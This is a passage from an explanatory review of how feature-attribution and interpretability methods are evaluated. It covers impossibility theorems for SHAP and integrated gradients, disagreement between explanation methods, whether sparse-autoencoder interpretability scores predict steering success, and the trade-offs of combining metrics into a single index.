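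Researchers can often find out why two measures disagree. If the scores move closer together as the number of random draws increases, noise caused part of the disagreement. If the measures still give opposite rankings on a small model with known outputs, researchers have to decide which comparison matches the intended use.

### What attributions can't guarantee

Some pairs of measures conflict because no attribution can do well on both. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete, in yet another sense of the word, if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of reference inputs. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own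 function alone.

Two popular methods, SHAP and integrated gradients, have both properties. SHAP averages a feature's effect over combinations of the other features. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a reference input to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the change in the feature between the two inputs.

Attributions that satisfy completeness can fail to show how a model responds to small changes in the input. Suppose two models each have one feature, with a reference value of 0. Model A is f(x) = x. Model B is f(x) = 3x up to x = 0.5 and f(x) = 2 − x above that. Both output 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so a complete method must give the feature an attribution of 1 at x = 1 in both models. But increasing x slightly from 1 raises A's output and lowers B's.

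Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem is general under two further assumptions:

- The feature can vary around the input, and the reference data include values outside the range the user is asking about.
- The models are flexible enough to show any behaviour of interest within that range and follow simple bent lines outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually are.

Suppose a user applies some rule to the attribution to decide which of two behaviours the model has, such as a rising or a falling output. Let sensitivity and specificity be the rule's worst-case chances of recognising each behaviour. Then

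sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Without further assumptions about the model or the data, a feature attribution can't guarantee a better answer than a coin toss, which is right half the time, whichever answer is true. This applies to a loan applicant who wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature, and to a doctor who wants to know whether a model responds to a watermark on an X-ray. Even an attribution of zero does not show that the model ignores the feature.

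The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions could still work well on typical models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was near chance. The image tests changed one pixel at a time, so they do not show how well attributions work for larger regions.

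The gradient still shows how the output responds to sufficiently small changes in the input, and all the methods Bilodeau and colleagues tested work on linear models. A user can also skip the attribution and run the model on many altered inputs. For example, they might want to know whether a 5% change in ten pixels can change the output by more than 1%. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if the output never changes faster than the input, about 20,000 runs would detect a real effect over 90% of the time and never give a false alarm. By the same formula, a single feature would need only five runs, so this approach is practical for a few features, but the number of runs grows quickly as features are added.

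The result also helps explain why measures disagree. For model B, the attribution of 1 has zero infidelity if the test removes the whole feature, because the output falls by 1. If the test lowers the feature by only 0.1, the attribution predicts a drop of 0.1, but the output rises by 0.1. A researcher should use the large change to explain the difference from the reference, and the small change to advise an applicant on a small improvement.

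*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated. Suppose two columns are nearly identical and the random seed used in training determines which one the model uses. A ranking that is faithful to each trained model has to change with the seed, which lowers its stability score. In *Signal or noise?*, attributions for models that classify heart recordings had an average correlation of only 0.52 when the models differed only in their random seed. Some of that variation may reflect real differences between the models, so a low stability score does not show that the attributions were wrong. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes attributing to groups of features as a way around it.

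### Disagreement between explanations

Disagreement between measures is easy to confuse with disagreement between explanation methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The researchers then defined six ways to compare two attributions. The simplest is

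feature agreement = number of features in both top-k lists / k

If two methods share three of their top five features, feature agreement is 0.6. Stricter versions also require the shared features to have the same rank, the same sign or both.

Agreement between methods varied greatly. For a neural network that classified news articles, methods usually gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top features. For photographs divided into regions, LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90. When the features were individual pixels, the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, was 0.001.

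These comparisons do not use the model, so they cannot show which explanation is right. Two methods can agree even if both are wrong, and they can both be right but disagree because they measure different things. For the model f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 5), the gradient is (2, 1), and multiplying it by the input gives (2, 5). The gradient correctly ranks x₁ first by the effect of a small change, and the product correctly ranks x₂ first by contribution to the output of 7. Krishna and colleagues found that these two methods consistently disagreed on tabular data.

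Krishna and colleagues showed participants pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. The researchers call for better measures to help people choose, but these would help only if they agreed with one another or if someone could justify using a particular one.

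*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that explanation methods agree more. If this training makes a model closer to linear, the methods may agree because the model's behavior is simpler. Once agreement is a training goal, it is weaker evidence that the explanations are faithful, so a researcher would need to test faithfulness separately.

### Interpretability scores and usefulness

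A measure of interpretability might still be valuable if it predicted which explanations were useful. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested this with steering, which makes a concept appear in a language model's text by strengthening a latent as the model writes. They trained 90 autoencoders of five types on three language models, with six levels of L0. A language model rated the steered text from 0 to 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is 0 if any of them is 0.

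The rank correlation between the automated interpretability score and the steering score was 0.298. The researchers used Kendall's version, which compares every pair of autoencoders, so this value means that the two scores put about 65% of pairs in the same order. Guessing would give 50%. The relationship was stronger for sparser autoencoders:

| Approximate L0 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 |
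| 80 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.18 |
| 520 | −0.22 |
| 820 | −0.05 |

Each row covers only 15 autoencoders, and only the result for an L0 of 50 was statistically significant. The negative values are therefore poor evidence that interpretability makes steering worse. The overall correlation is probably weak partly because the automated score tests which text activates a latent, whereas steering depends on how the latent affects the output.

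Wang, Hu and colleagues then selected latents that strongly changed the model's confidence in its next word. This raised average steering scores from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, still far below the maximum of 2. The correlation between the autoencoders' interpretability scores and the percentage improvement in steering scores was only −0.07, not clearly different from zero.

The researchers conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the latents that steer most effectively. Their calculation does not test this directly, because it uses each autoencoder's original score instead of the interpretability of the selected latents. Autoencoders that already steered well also had less room for a large percentage improvement.

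Comparisons with simpler methods had already raised doubts about the usefulness of sparse autoencoders. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for steering and for detecting concepts in text, using two Gemma 2 models. Prompting, which instructs the model to include the concept, was best for steering, followed by finetuning. The difference in means, which subtracts the model's average activity on texts without the concept from its average on texts with it, was among the best methods for detection. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either task.

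The simpler methods had an advantage because they learned from labelled examples of each concept, whereas the autoencoders relied on automatically generated descriptions of their latents. The benchmark also took its concepts from those descriptions. If a description was wrong, a latent could fail the test even though it was useful for a different concept.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested whether better labels would help. They matched latents with the tags users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the best matches among latents that seemed to affect the output, and chose a steering strength for each. The autoencoders then came close to LoRA, a form of finetuning that takes relatively little compute, but still did worse than prompting.

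This is good evidence that poor labels and poor selection contributed to the earlier result. It does not show that autoencoders can steer towards every concept a user might want, since Jørgensen and Hansen tested the concepts with the best matches. Their method also needs labelled data, which removes one of the main advantages of autoencoders over simpler methods.

They also found signs that autoencoders with high L0 can steer well, and they contrast this with the results of Wang, Hu and colleagues. The two findings are compatible, because an autoencoder can steer well even if its interpretability score does not predict that it will.

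The choice of dataset can determine whether a comparison of concept-detection methods is informative. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared classifiers that use autoencoder latents with simpler baselines on many datasets. All the listed scores were between 0.99 and 1.00 on one dataset, while they ranged from 0.55 to 0.86 on another. When every method scores near the maximum on a dataset, the comparison can't show whether the autoencoder adds anything.

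### One index or separate scores

One response to disagreement is to combine several scores into an index. Schiller and colleagues conclude that no single metric is sufficient, but they combine their metrics into an overall score for each method. An index is convenient when someone has to choose one method, and researchers who use one can less easily report only the scores that favour their own work.

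The weight given to each measure can determine which method wins. Suppose method A scores 0.9 for faithfulness and 0.5 for stability, while method B scores 0.7 and 0.8. With equal weights, B wins by 0.75 to 0.70. If faithfulness counts twice as much as stability, A wins by 0.77 to 0.73. A lender checking the reasons for a loan denial and a researcher looking for patterns across many models could reasonably choose different weights.

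An index that combines many measures can still mostly reflect one kind of test. In the study of scanned documents by Saifullah and colleagues, five removal scores agreed strongly with one another. If an index weighted those five scores and one measure of stability equally, removing features would account for five-sixths of the weight.

Measures can also disagree because they combine scores differently. An ordinary average lets a high score make up for a low one, so a steered text rated 2 for fluency, 2 for following the instruction and 0 for the concept would get 1.33. AxBench uses the harmonic mean, which gives 0, a sensible result because the steering failed. For explanations, there is rarely such a clear reason to prefer one formula. Separate scores let readers apply their own priorities. A combined index is most useful when researchers report it alongside those scores and choose its weights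 for a stated purpose before seeing the results.
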